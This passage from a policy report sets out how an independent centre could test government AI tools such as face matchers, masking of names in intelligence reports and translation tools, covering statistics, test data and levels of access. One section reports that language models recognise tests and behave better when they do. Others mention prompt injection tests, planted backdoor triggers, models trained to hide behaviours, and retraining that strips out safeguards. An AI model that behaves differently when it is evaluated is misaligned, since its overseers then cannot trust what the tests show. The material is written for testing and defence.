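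A search tool can also merge the files of two people, for example because they share a name and a birthday. Suppose it holds one file for each of 10,000 people and wrongly joins 500 pairs, with no file in more than one pair. Then 1,000 people, a tenth of the total, have someone else's history in their profile. The share of people affected is a better measure than the error rate per pair, which looks negligible at 0.001% because 10,000 files form about 50 million possible pairs. Testers should also count how often the tool splits one person's records between two profiles, since stricter matching rules reduce wrong mergers but cause more splits.

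Intelligence agencies often mask a US person's name in a report, replacing it with a phrase such as "a US person", unless the reader needs to know the name. To test whether a tool follows this practice, testers can plant invented US persons in the records and count how many it identifies to a user who is not entitled to the names. The count should include indirect disclosures, such as describing someone as the mayor of a small town. Testers also need to count the names the tool withholds from users who are entitled to them, because a tool could avoid every disclosure by refusing every question.

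A tool can give different answers to the same question. If it reveals a masked name one time in ten, a user who asks five times has about a 41% chance of getting the name (1 − 0.9^5). Testers should repeat each question and report how many names the tool revealed at least once, as well as the average rate per attempt.

### Privacy leakage and resistance to attack

A model may leak its training data. Testers can prompt it with the beginning of a training record and count how often it completes the rest. They can also check whether an outsider could tell that a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from terrorism investigations, the record's presence alone reveals that the agency had a file on the person.

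An average can again mislead. Suppose testers take 1,000 records, half of them from the training data, and simulate an attacker who tries to tell which records those are. The attacker is certain, and right, about 40 records and guesses the other 960. The attacker gets about 520 right, or 52%, barely better than guessing, but has learned for certain whether 40 people's records were in the training data. The centre should therefore report how many records an attacker can classify with near certainty.

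Grother describes several attacks on face recognition. In spoofing, an attacker imitates someone else, for example with a photograph or a mask. In evasion, a person on a watchlist changes their appearance to avoid a match. In morphing, two people blend their faces into one passport photograph so that both can travel on the same document. Software that examines the blended photograph alone may miss morphing methods it was not trained on, so a centre should test it with methods the developer has not seen.

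The basic measure is the share of attacks that succeed, reported with the attackers' skill, time, number of attempts and knowledge of the system. For a language model, testers can hide instructions in some of the documents it summarises, then compare the results with its summaries of clean copies. They should also measure how much the defences burden ordinary people, because a spoof detector that rejects one traveller in 50 creates a long queue.

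### How many trials are enough

A system that makes no errors in n independent trials may still have a true error rate above zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

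A centre needs about 300 error-free trials to claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. To make the second claim about each of eight demographic groups, it needs about 240,000, because trials on one group don't count towards another. If only 1,000 of 30,000 error-free trials involved women over 65, the centre could claim only that the error rate for those women is below about 1 in 330.

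A single error in 30,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300, so a zero-error test can easily fail good systems. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. With 100,000 trials, a centre could allow up to four errors and still support the claim that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the same software would pass about 44% of the time. The centre should fix the number of trials and the permitted errors in advance, because testers who stop whenever the results look good will pass too many systems.

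The trials must also be independent, and searches using different pictures of the same person are not. At a threshold of 0.90, the National Physical Laboratory found no false positives in 3,914 searches. If all the searches were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be about 1 in 1,300. But the pictures came from only 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture will probably do so in the next. If each person's pictures all gave the same result, the limit would be about 1 in 130.

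At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's standard error for the overall false positive rate was 0.5 percentage points, roughly twice what 3,914 independent searches would give. The searches therefore gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The volunteers included just 60 Black women. If each woman is cautiously counted as one trial, even a result with no false positives in this group could rule out only rates above about 1 in 20.

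Comparing many groups also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. If testers compare 20 pairs of groups that do not differ, using the usual 5% significance level each time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one pair will appear different. A stricter level reduces these false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. Testers can instead name the most important comparisons beforehand and repeat the test on new people when an unexpected difference appears.

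False negatives usually take fewer trials to measure because agencies tolerate more of them. Sixty trials without a miss support a claim that a camera misses fewer than 5% of listed people. If the true rate is about 5%, a test with a thousand volunteers would measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points. A centre can run that test in a hall with real cameras, but it can hardly bring in 240,000 volunteers, so it will need stored photographs to measure rare false positives. If it has enough suitable photographs for only 3,000 independent trials in one group, the strongest claim it can make for that group is a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000.

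## Choosing test data and realistic conditions

Software tested on clear photographs may fail far more often when used on the street, so a centre has to make its tests resemble the agency's work. The centre also needs data like the agency's own, which may be secret or concern people who never agreed to a test.

### Domain shift and the Stanford protocol

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 Stanford University white paper by Ho, Black and colleagues, warns against relying on vendors' scores. The main reason it gives is domain shift, a difference between the data a developer used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use. Patterns that machine-learning software learns from one collection of pictures may not hold in another. Vendors at the time reported accuracy above 99% on collections such as Labeled Faces in the Wild. The creators of that collection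 had warned that no score on it showed an algorithm to be fit for commercial use, because it contained few women, few people from many ethnic groups and few badly lit faces.

Two agencies can also get different results from the same software on the same pictures, which the white paper calls institutional shift. For example, Amazon advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%, but one sheriff's office said it set no threshold.

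The paper proposes a protocol for buyers and vendors:

1. The vendor discloses the pictures it used for training and testing, so that the buyer can see how they differ from its own.
2. The vendor lets the buyer and outside testers run the software on the buyer's pictures, for which they know the right answers.
3. The buyer keeps some of these pictures back for the test, and decides before deployment which error rates it will accept.
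4. The vendor documents every change to the model or its training data, and a change can trigger a new test.
5. The buyer tests how the software's output affects its staff's decisions.

Disclosing the training pictures is the hardest step, because privacy or intellectual property law may forbid it. As a fallback, the white paper suggests a random sample, so that the vendor cannot hand-pick the pictures. The vendor publishes a hash of every picture, a string of characters that identifies the file without revealing what it shows. The buyer chooses hashes at random, and the vendor hands over the matching pictures. A dishonest vendor could still leave embarrassing pictures off the list. A centre does not need the training pictures if it can run the software on the agency's pictures, because it can then count the errors directly, whereas comparing the two collections only suggests where errors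 may occur.

### Three levels of testing

An algorithm test feeds stored data to the software alone, as NIST does with face recognition. Testers can run millions of comparisons, repeat them exactly and rank competing products. No other level of testing can measure very rare false positives. But the test starts with stored pictures, so it cannot reveal that a camera fails to detect people with dark skin and therefore never photographs them. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), which runs the DHS-sponsored Maryland Test Facility, gave this example in evidence to Maryland's legislature. It added that stored pictures go out of date, as they did when travellers began wearing masks in 2020.

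In a scenario test, volunteers use the complete system, including its cameras and databases, in a simulated place of use. This can expose a badly placed camera or a confusing instruction. In a 2018 study of eleven commercial systems, the laboratory traced much of the difference in accuracy across skin tones to the cameras. However, a scenario test involves too few people to measure rare errors, and volunteers may behave better than tired travellers.

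In a field test, testers examine the system where the agency uses it, with real weather, queues and staff, but they often do not know the right answers. For example, if officers search only the bags that a weapons scanner flags, testers can count the false positives but will never learn which unflagged bags held a weapon. They can partly solve this by sending through colleagues who carry dummy weapons or whose photographs are on a test watchlist.

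The laboratory recommends using NIST's results to choose a shortlist, then scenario tests to select a product. A centre should add a limited field test before an agency relies on the system widely.

DHS took a similar approach in 2026 with cameras that photograph people leaving the country on foot, according to *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026). It invited six companies to Maryland and selected three systems. It then built a replica of the border exit, where the vendors could install and test their prototypes before taking them to the Progreso International Bridge in Texas. At the bridge, the cameras had to work despite hats, umbrellas and darkness.

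A CBP official said that the quality of image capture exceeded expectations by day and night. That is encouraging, but a good image does not guarantee a correct match, and Edwards reports no error rates. Signs on the bridge told US citizens they could opt out. If many did, the trial revealed less about US citizens than about other travellers.

### The Maryland Test Facility

The laboratory that runs the facility belongs to SAIC, a contractor that assembles technology for the government. The laboratory is independent of most vendors, but a centre that hired it would have to check that SAIC was not installing the system under test. It has tested biometric products since 2014 and had examined more than 200 by 2022.

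For a scenario test, staff recruit local people in planned proportions by race, sex and age. An outside ethics board approves the test. Staff explain to the whole group what data they will collect, then ask each person for consent in a private room, with white noise so that nobody outside can overhear. Volunteers can take part without letting the laboratory publish their pictures. They report their own race, sex and age, and staff measure their skin tone with an instrument. A number replaces each name in the data.

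The volunteers then use the system as they would at a boarding gate, for example. Staff record whether the camera took a usable picture, whether the software identified the person, how long this took and how satisfied the person was. The choice of camera can matter a great deal. In one set of pictures taken on the same day in the same light, a person's skin tone changes visibly from camera to camera.

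Scenario tests, unlike algorithm tests, can also measure how often cameras capture bystanders. In 2022 the facility tested 40 combinations of cameras and matching software, and 37 captured fewer than 1% of the volunteers standing outside the opt-in area (IAPP, *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'*, 2023).

The facility's recent Remote Identity Validation Rally tested software that checks a person's identity using a smartphone. In one part, 16 systems compared selfies with the photographs on identity documents. The test used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals. Three rejected genuine users more than half the time.

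When the impostor resembled the document's owner in traits such as age, sex and race, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high, and only 7 of the 16 systems kept their rate acceptable (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). A criminal who borrows a passport will naturally choose one from somebody similar, so a centre that paired people at random would miss most of this risk.

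Another part tested whether 18 systems could distinguish a live face from a photograph, mask or other imitation. Volunteers tried the six "active" systems in person, while the facility ran the 12 "passive" ones on stored samples. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the requirement for stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

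In *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the vendor announced that its system had stopped every attack. No other system did so. But according to Biometric Update's figures, the system with that perfect score also rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit.

Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that DHS has since planned a second round with tougher data. A centre will also have to update its tests as products and attacks improve. It could use the Maryland facility to test most face, fingerprint and iris systems, but would need other specialists for translation tools and risk scores.

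### Advice on field tests for law enforcement

In September 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, published *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools*, a checklist for testing AI in police work. The subcommittee that prepared it included people from the Miami police, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union. The subcommittee wanted OMB to recommend that federal law enforcement agencies test tools in the field against a baseline of how officers perform without them. An agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under the same policy and in similar conditions. Agencies would have to publish their plans and results, even for tools they rejected, and state and local police would get federal money for tests.

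The checklist ranks test methods by how well they separate a tool's effect from everything else. The lowest-ranked method is a comparison with a similar case that officers handled without the tool. The highest-ranked is a blind randomised trial, in which testers randomly choose which cases get the tool and officers don't know whether a lead came from it.

One of its examples shows why the ranking matters. A study of the Miami police's Real Time Crime Center found that the odds of solving a violent crime were 66% higher in cases the centre assisted than in similar cases without its help. If police would otherwise solve 30 cases in 100, that means about 42. But nobody assigned the cases at random, so detectives may have taken the more promising ones to the centre. Police also usually count a case as solved when they arrest someone, so a tool that led them to the wrong person could raise the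 figure.

Randomising the use of a tool on real suspects raises ethical problems, because a bad lead could get someone wrongly detained. For a high-stakes system, a centre could instead have officers work through closed cases with and without the tool, and run live trials only on decisions that a second team can check before anyone acts.

The full committee approved the recommendations unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*. The recommendations seem to have had little effect. The subcommittee ended its work in 2024, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. In July 2026 NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no future meetings of the parent committee. The committee wanted OMB to amend a memorandum, but OMB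 has replaced it with M-25-21, which does not require agencies to publish field-test plans and results. A centre can still use the checklist without anyone's approval.

### Three sources of test data

A centre can test with the agency's operational records, with data from volunteers, or with synthetic data, which a computer generates or a tester invents.

| | Operational records | Volunteers' data | Synthetic data |
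|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, but some recorded answers are wrong | Good if the setting is realistic | Varies, and testers must check it |
| Privacy law | Needs a legal basis for this new use | Must stay within what people agreed to | Few limits, unless it reproduces real people |
| Classification | Often secret | Usually unclassified | Usually unclassified, unless built from secret records |
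| Consent | Rare | Yes | May be missing for the real data behind it |
| Small groups | Only those the agency has encountered | Possible, but costly to recruit | Many examples, perhaps with little variety |

Operational records include the poorly lit photos and misspelt names that a system will have to process in use, but their recorded answers need checking. If officers mark a face match as "confirmed" whenever they act on it, a tester who treats those marks as the truth will be grading the software against its own answers. Cases in which fingerprints or a court later established the person's identity would be better, although they are not typical of all cases.

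The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies disclose records about US citizens and lawful permanent residents. An agency that wants to give such records to an outside centre without those people's consent needs one of the act's exceptions, such as a published "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records. The agency should identify an exception before the test, because publishing a new routine use takes time. Further rules limit who may see and keep intercepted messages. The Maryland laboratory processes operational data separately, on government computers approved for the purpose. A centre could do the same, or send its testers to the agency and take away only the error counts.

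Volunteers solve the problem of consent, but recruiting them is slow. In the summer of 2023 DHS found no collection that contained both selfies and identity documents from the same people (Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*), so it recruited 1,633 paid volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the test made more than 1,000 comparisons of a person with their own document and more than 500,000 between different people. The 500,000 comparisons reuse the same people, so they are not independent trials.

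Ordinary recruitment finds too few people from small groups. If one local resident in 200 belongs to a group, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five of its members. A centre would have to recruit more through community organisations or in another city. To test translation tools, it could pay relatives to talk freely to each other over an ordinary phone line. A script read aloud in a studio would lack the interruptions and half-finished sentences that cause many translation mistakes.

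Synthetic data suit tests that require knowing exactly what the records contain, such as the test for masked names. Synthetic pictures are much less reliable for measuring rare errors in face recognition. A generator trained on pictures of 200 people from a small group can produce 30,000 faces, but they may be variations on those 200. Testers can check the synthetic faces by running the same face-recognition software on a few hundred real pictures. If the error rates differ clearly, testers should not use the synthetic faces to estimate how often the system will fail.

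Whatever the source, a centre should keep its best test data sequestered, meaning that the developer has never seen them and cannot obtain them. The Maryland laboratory compares a developer who has the test data to a student who knows the exam questions. Photographs from the internet are a poor choice because the developer may already have trained on them, and because they rarely come with reliable information about a person's age or race.

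### Holding data on US persons to protect them

To find out whether an airport system wrongly matches naturalised citizens from West Africa more often than other travellers, a centre seems to need their photographs, labelled with citizenship and birthplace. Such a file would put the people it was meant to protect at risk, because someone could steal it or an agency could search it for suspects.

Privacy rules can make it harder to test how accurate a system is for US citizens. When CBP introduced face comparison at the Laredo border crossing, it said it would delete US citizens' photographs within 12 hours but store those of foreign nationals (HSToday's *CBP introduces biometric facial comparison at Laredo Port of Entry*). Under such a rule, the agency has a growing collection of photographs for measuring errors on foreign nationals but almost none for measuring errors on citizens.

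A centre could run its test before the deletion deadline. Its program would run on CBP's computers, check each match against the traveller's passport and keep only the totals for each group. Nobody could recheck a doubtful case later, so the centre would need to test the counting program carefully beforehand. It could also use foreign nationals as stand-ins, because face-comparison software does not take citizenship into account. The centre may learn a good deal about how the software performs on Nigerian-born Americans by testing it on pictures of Nigerian visitors, if their ages and the quality of the pictures are similar. It could then test the software on paid American volunteers to check whether the results carry over.

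Intercepted calls are harder to use as test data because measuring mistranslations of Americans' calls requires somebody to establish which callers are Americans and listen to them. Testers could use only calls that analysts have already opened lawfully, but analysts chose those calls because they looked interesting, so the error rate may not apply to the rest. Volunteers' calls are a better start. If the centre still needs intercepted ones, it should decide on a small number in advance, perhaps 300, and have the agency's own cleared linguists check them.

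Without legal limits, each test that uses US persons' data could become another search of people whom no one suspects. A statute that lets a centre hold this data should therefore allow its use only for testing, forbid searching it for any investigation and set a deletion date. It should also specify what testers must do if they come across evidence of a crime.

### Operators as part of the system

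In the earlier airport example, fewer than 1% of about 1,000 alerts were correct. If officers compare the pictures carefully and dismiss 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the correct ones, about 100 false alerts and nine correct ones remain, so roughly 8% of the people they stop are on the list. Officers using the same software who act on every alert would stop about 900 more innocent people.

Ho and colleagues propose experiments to measure what operators contribute. Testers can show officers sets of faces and tell only half of them, chosen at random, that software picked the candidates. If those officers accept more matches, they are relying too much on the software. In another experiment, testers shuffle the software's confidence scores to see whether officers pay attention to them. In a third, they leave a random share of cases to the old method for comparison. A centre should shuffle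 scores only in simulated cases, because doing so in a live case could lead an officer to the wrong person.

The people in such a test should be officers who will use the system, working with their normal training and time limits. Officers may trust an alert if half the earlier ones in the exercise were correct, but may stop looking carefully after dismissing 200 false alerts in a row. Testers should therefore include long runs with very few correct alerts, even though this makes each trial slower.

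Officers may also take more care when they know somebody is watching. Airport security partly addresses this with X-ray machines that can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, so that screeners do not know which bags are tests. A centre could similarly insert simulated matches into an ordinary shift, provided a supervisor can intervene before an officer stops anyone.

### Models that recognise a test

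Some language models can also tell when they are being evaluated. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92. The experiment asked the models directly, so it does not show how often they notice without being asked, or whether noticing changes what they do.

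Anthropic reports in its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, bad behaviour became more common in some cases. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before deployment less reliable.

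The danger for a testing centre is that a tool may perform better in tests than in real use. Suppose a search tool reveals a masked name in 1% of ordinary requests, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of the centre's tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true one. Running 100,000 more trials of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 0.2%.

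A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters less for mistakes caused by a lack of skill. A translation model that cannot process a dialect will translate it badly even if it recognises the test. Recognition matters more when the model could behave either way, such as in revealing a name, refusing an improper request or obeying an instruction hidden in a document.

Testers can make their cases harder to recognise as tests by copying the form of genuine requests, including the typing errors, abbreviations and routine questions. Invented people called John Doe with tidy two-page files are an obvious sign of a test. Before the test, the centre can check whether another model can distinguish its cases from real ones. If that model does much better than guessing, the testers should rewrite the cases, though a poor score does not prove that the tool under test will also fail to distinguish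 them.

The best check of whether a test is realistic is to compare its results with a sample of the tool's ordinary work. If reviewers find ten times as many revealed names in the agency's logs as the test predicted, they should distrust the test, even if the model never mentioned being tested. The centre can also mix planted requests about invented people into the normal flow, but it must keep those people in a separate copy of the records so that no analyst opens an investigation into them.

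## Testing software installed at the centre

Testers who hold their own copy of a program can later prove exactly what they tested. But a copy is useful only if it matches what the agency will run, so the first and last steps of the procedure are to identify the software.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the border agency wants to buy a face matcher for an airport watchlist. The test would go as follows:

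1. The centre, the agency and the developer agree in writing on the version, the alert threshold and other settings, the type of computer and the size of the watchlist.
2. The developer delivers the program, and the centre records a cryptographic fingerprint of every file.
3. The centre installs the program on machines with no outside connection.
4. Testers run a few hundred practice pictures and check that they get the same scores as the developer.
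5. They run the sequestered data.
6. They record errors, speed and crashes.
7. They fingerprint the files on the agency's computers and compare the two sets.

A cryptographic fingerprint is a hash, like the ones that Ho and colleagues proposed for training pictures. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing even one character in the file produces a completely different result. If the centre and the agency get the same 64 characters from their copies, the copies are almost certainly identical. The centre should fingerprint each file separately, including model files, settings and supporting libraries as well as the main program. A licence key may legitimately differ between sites, and a single fingerprint for the whole package would then never match. The centre should also keep the delivered copy in case somebody later finds a weakness in the hash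 method.

The isolated machines prevent the matcher from sending secret test pictures to its developer or fetching an update during the test. They also expose hidden dependencies, because if the matcher stops working without a network, part of it is a cloud-based service.

The practice pictures reveal installation mistakes. For example, a tester who accidentally swaps the red and blue parts of each picture may get poor results from good software. Scores can differ slightly between processors because of rounding, so the parties should agree in advance how large a difference they will accept. The practice pictures must not come from the sequestered data, since the developer will see them.

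The error rate should include crashes. Suppose testers search for 10,000 people on the watchlist, and the program crashes on 300 of the pictures and misses 97 of the other 9,700 people. Leaving out the crashes would give a false negative rate of 1%, but the program would miss 397 of the 10,000 people, or about 4%.

Testers should also check apparent errors against the records before attributing them to the software. NIST (2019) replaced the police photographs in one of its tests with a set whose identity labels were more reliable, and the measured rate of missed matches fell substantially because some of the earlier misses had been NIST's own labelling mistakes.

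For the last step, the centre's own staff should calculate the fingerprints on the agency's servers, and return unannounced to repeat the check. They should also run the practice pictures through the agency's system, because the hardware or a setting stored elsewhere could change the scores even when matching fingerprints show that the files are the same.

### NIST's face recognition test

NIST has tested face-recognition software since 2000. It renamed its main programme from the Face Recognition Vendor Test to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation but kept the existing procedures. NIST closed the programme for an upgrade in August 2025. According to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, it planned to reopen that September with new computing equipment and new datasets. Some of the published hardware rules are older than the upgrade.

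Any organisation can take part free of charge, but not anonymously. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to NIST's standard interface, runs a validation package, and sends NIST an encrypted and digitally signed submission. *Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), the test plan for searches, called for four folders containing the compiled program, its model and settings files, a note of the version, and the validation results. NIST does not accept source code, so it runs the program without seeing how it works.

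The standard interface is a set of commands that every submission must support. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the commands for one-to-one comparisons. One command starts the software. Another turns a photograph into a template, which is a numerical description of the face, and a third compares two templates and returns a similarity score. NIST stores the templates and chooses which to compare. If the software can't find a face, it must still return a template, so the picture stays in the test. With this interface, NIST can run the same test on hundreds of products. The vendor Neurotechnology counts 451 algorithms in the current one-to-one results, with one listed for each developer.

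NIST's work follows a fixed order: validation, timing, full evaluation, report and publication (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops, tells the developer what happened and asks for a corrected version. For the search track, a developer must also have shown high accuracy in one-to-one comparisons (NIST, 2019).

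The time limits in the 2023 interface are 1.5 seconds to make a template and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two, both medians on a single processor core. These limits let NIST finish its work, but they are a poor guide to how long an agency's searches take. At 0.1 milliseconds each, comparing one face with Mobile Fortify's 1.2 billion images one by one would take a single core about 33 hours. To answer in five seconds, the service would need about 24,000 cores, a much faster comparison, or a method that skips most of the images. Such a method may miss the right person, so a centre has to test the search system as well as the comparison software.

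NIST also stopped accepting software that needs graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. An agency that runs its software on graphics processors may therefore be using a version NIST has never tested.

To protect the test itself, NIST also forbids the software from contacting a server or opening any file that the interface doesn't allow. If NIST catches a violation, it stops all tests for that developer and deletes the developer's reports. The software must also give the same answer to the same input, whatever it has processed before, so it cannot learn from the test pictures. A centre could copy this rule for a face matcher but not for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. For such an assistant, testers could restore a clean copy before each trial and run a separate trial after a week of simulated use.

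Developers may submit software once every four calendar months. A number in the program's file name identifies each submission. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name, with error rates for each dataset, population group and type of image, as well as speed, memory use and file sizes. It updates the reports when new algorithms finish testing, but normally runs only each developer's two latest submissions on new data.

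The tester can make mistakes too. Engineers at Trueface, a face-recognition company, found that NIST's comparison times were slower than their own on equivalent machines, and contacted NIST several times. Biometric Update's *Trueface jumps into top ten in genuine face biometric template matching time* says the times in NIST's report later improved although Trueface had submitted nothing new. NIST did not confirm the reason. Before reporting results like these, a centre should give developers a short period to challenge them, without letting the developers see the sequestered data.

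NIST does not check what an agency installs. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) says a submission "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". NIST publishes the version note so that buyers can ask for the software it tested, but they have to check for themselves that they received it.

The same approach can work for software other than face recognition. In 2024 NIST planned a pilot test of speaker-recognition software on sequestered data, in response to interest within the US government (*Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024*). In the newer AI Technology Evaluation, an organisation can supply a private dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform on them. An agency could use this to compare models on unclassified documents before choosing one, but it would still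 need a test of the finished tool.

### What each degree of access reveals

Even when a copy is installed on the centre's own machine, testers may only be able to send it inputs and read its outputs, which researchers call black-box access. With white-box access, testers can also examine and retrain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call access to source code, training data and development records "outside-the-box". A developer can provide these materials without the weights, or vice versa.

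| What testers receive | What they can do | What they may find |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed program | Choose inputs and read outputs | Error rates, slow responses, crashes, differences between groups |
| Model weights | Calculate inputs likely to cause failure, examine internal activity, retrain the model | Hidden triggers, abilities that earlier training suppressed |
| Source code and training records | Read the rules, search the training data, trace decisions | A faulty formula, unsuitable data, test pictures used in training |

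Terms for intermediate levels of access vary. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" access to mean a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the logs, instructions and document stores around a model, but not to its weights. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it should list the files and functions covered.

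Testers can measure how often a face matcher is wrong by running it as a sealed program, but this is much less useful for finding a rare, deliberate fault. Suppose somebody has tampered with the intercept tool so that it leaves a certain company out of its summaries whenever a caller uses an odd phrase. Testers could run 100,000 ordinary calls without meeting the phrase. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the output, and use these calculations to search for a failure. Casper and colleagues point out that such methods can find strings of nonsense text that break a model, which human testers would be unlikely to try.

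With the weights, testers can also examine what a model represents internally. Suppose an agency claims that its risk score ignores religion. Testers can train a simple program to guess applicants' religion from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, that supports the agency's claim, although a better program might succeed. If it succeeds, the model has the information but may not use it, so testers still need to change the details that indicate religion in some files and see whether the scores move.

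Retraining a model tests how well its safeguards hold. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of language models. An agency that retrains a model on its own documents could weaken the safeguards by accident. Before approving such changes, a centre could retrain a copy on similar documents and count how many masked names the copy reveals.

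Source code and training records may expose a fault before anyone runs a test. Someone reading the formula for ICE's Hurricane Score, for example, could have quickly spotted its circular use of supervision levels. Records also help to trace a fault to its source. If a translation tool fails on one dialect, the training records may show that the developer had almost no audio of that dialect.

However, testers with more access do not always find more problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for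 the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58%. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity were less effective than this one. One of them, meant to make models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

This weakens the claim that outside testers need a model's weights to find most hidden behaviour. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because some checks are impossible without them, and human specialists might use the internal tools better than the AI investigator did. The best tool also fed the models raw text without the usual chat format, which a finished product may not allow. A centre should therefore ask for direct control over the text that reaches the model, even if the developer refuses to release the weights.

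Documents cannot replace running the program. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the particular system. A developer's code may look correct while the installed version has the wrong settings.

The centre could reasonably accept a sealed program for most face matchers, if it can set the threshold and read every score. For a risk score, it should require the source code and training records. For a language model that handles intercepted messages, it should also ask for the weights, because an attacker has a strong reason to plant a fault in the model and an ordinary test sample is unlikely to trigger it.

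Developers rarely give outsiders this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those tests concerned dangerous capabilities, and the developers took part voluntarily. An agency buying a system has more bargaining power, provided it makes access and enough testing time conditions of the contract before it pays.

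Developers reasonably fear that testers will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that testers work in a secure room at the developer's premises, or write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Neither arrangement works well with classified data, which the developer may not be cleared to hold. For systems tested on such data, it would be better to bring the weights to the centre, store them on isolated machines, log every use and delete them on an agreed date.

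### When the tested system is not the one in use

The simplest failure is that a developer submits one version for testing and sells another. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) compared two algorithms from the company NEC. One made templates much faster but missed 20 times as many people. A buyer who saw the slower algorithm's results but received the faster one would have a much less accurate product under the same brand. Successive versions can also differ greatly. Paravision, another vendor, said its seventh-generation software made between 6.9% and 66.6% fewer errors than the sixth, depending on the test.

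If the fingerprints don't match, the installed software differs from the copy the centre tested. The cause may be innocent, such as a security patch or a version compiled for another operating system, so testers should run the practice pictures before accusing anyone. To prevent the problem, the agency could install the copy that the centre tested instead of getting a new one from the developer. The centre's agreement with developers would have to allow this, whereas NIST promises not to pass submissions to third parties without the developer's permission. The centre should also make the fingerprints with SHA-256 rather than MD5, an older method that NIST has used for fingerprints it published. Researchers have known since 2004 how to create two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

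An agency can also change the alert threshold, and with it the error rates, without altering the program. The program's fingerprint would stay the same, so the centre should fingerprint the settings file too and watch for sudden changes in alerts per thousand searches. Because the agency may have good reason to adjust the threshold, the centre should approve a range it has tested, and the software should block values outside that range and log who makes each change.

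Different hardware can cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose a developer compresses a matcher to run on officers' phones. The scores may change, or a search may run out of time and show up as "no match". Testers can look for practice scores that differ by more than the agreed amount and for searches that end exactly at the time limit. They should test the compressed version on the actual phones, and the agency should make the app display a time-out as an error.

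The watchlist can change after a test even if everything else stays the same, and a longer watchlist usually produces more false alerts. The number of entries is easiest to monitor, but a batch of old or blurred photographs can also change the results. The centre's approval should set a maximum watchlist size and a minimum picture quality, and require a new test if the agency breaches either limit.

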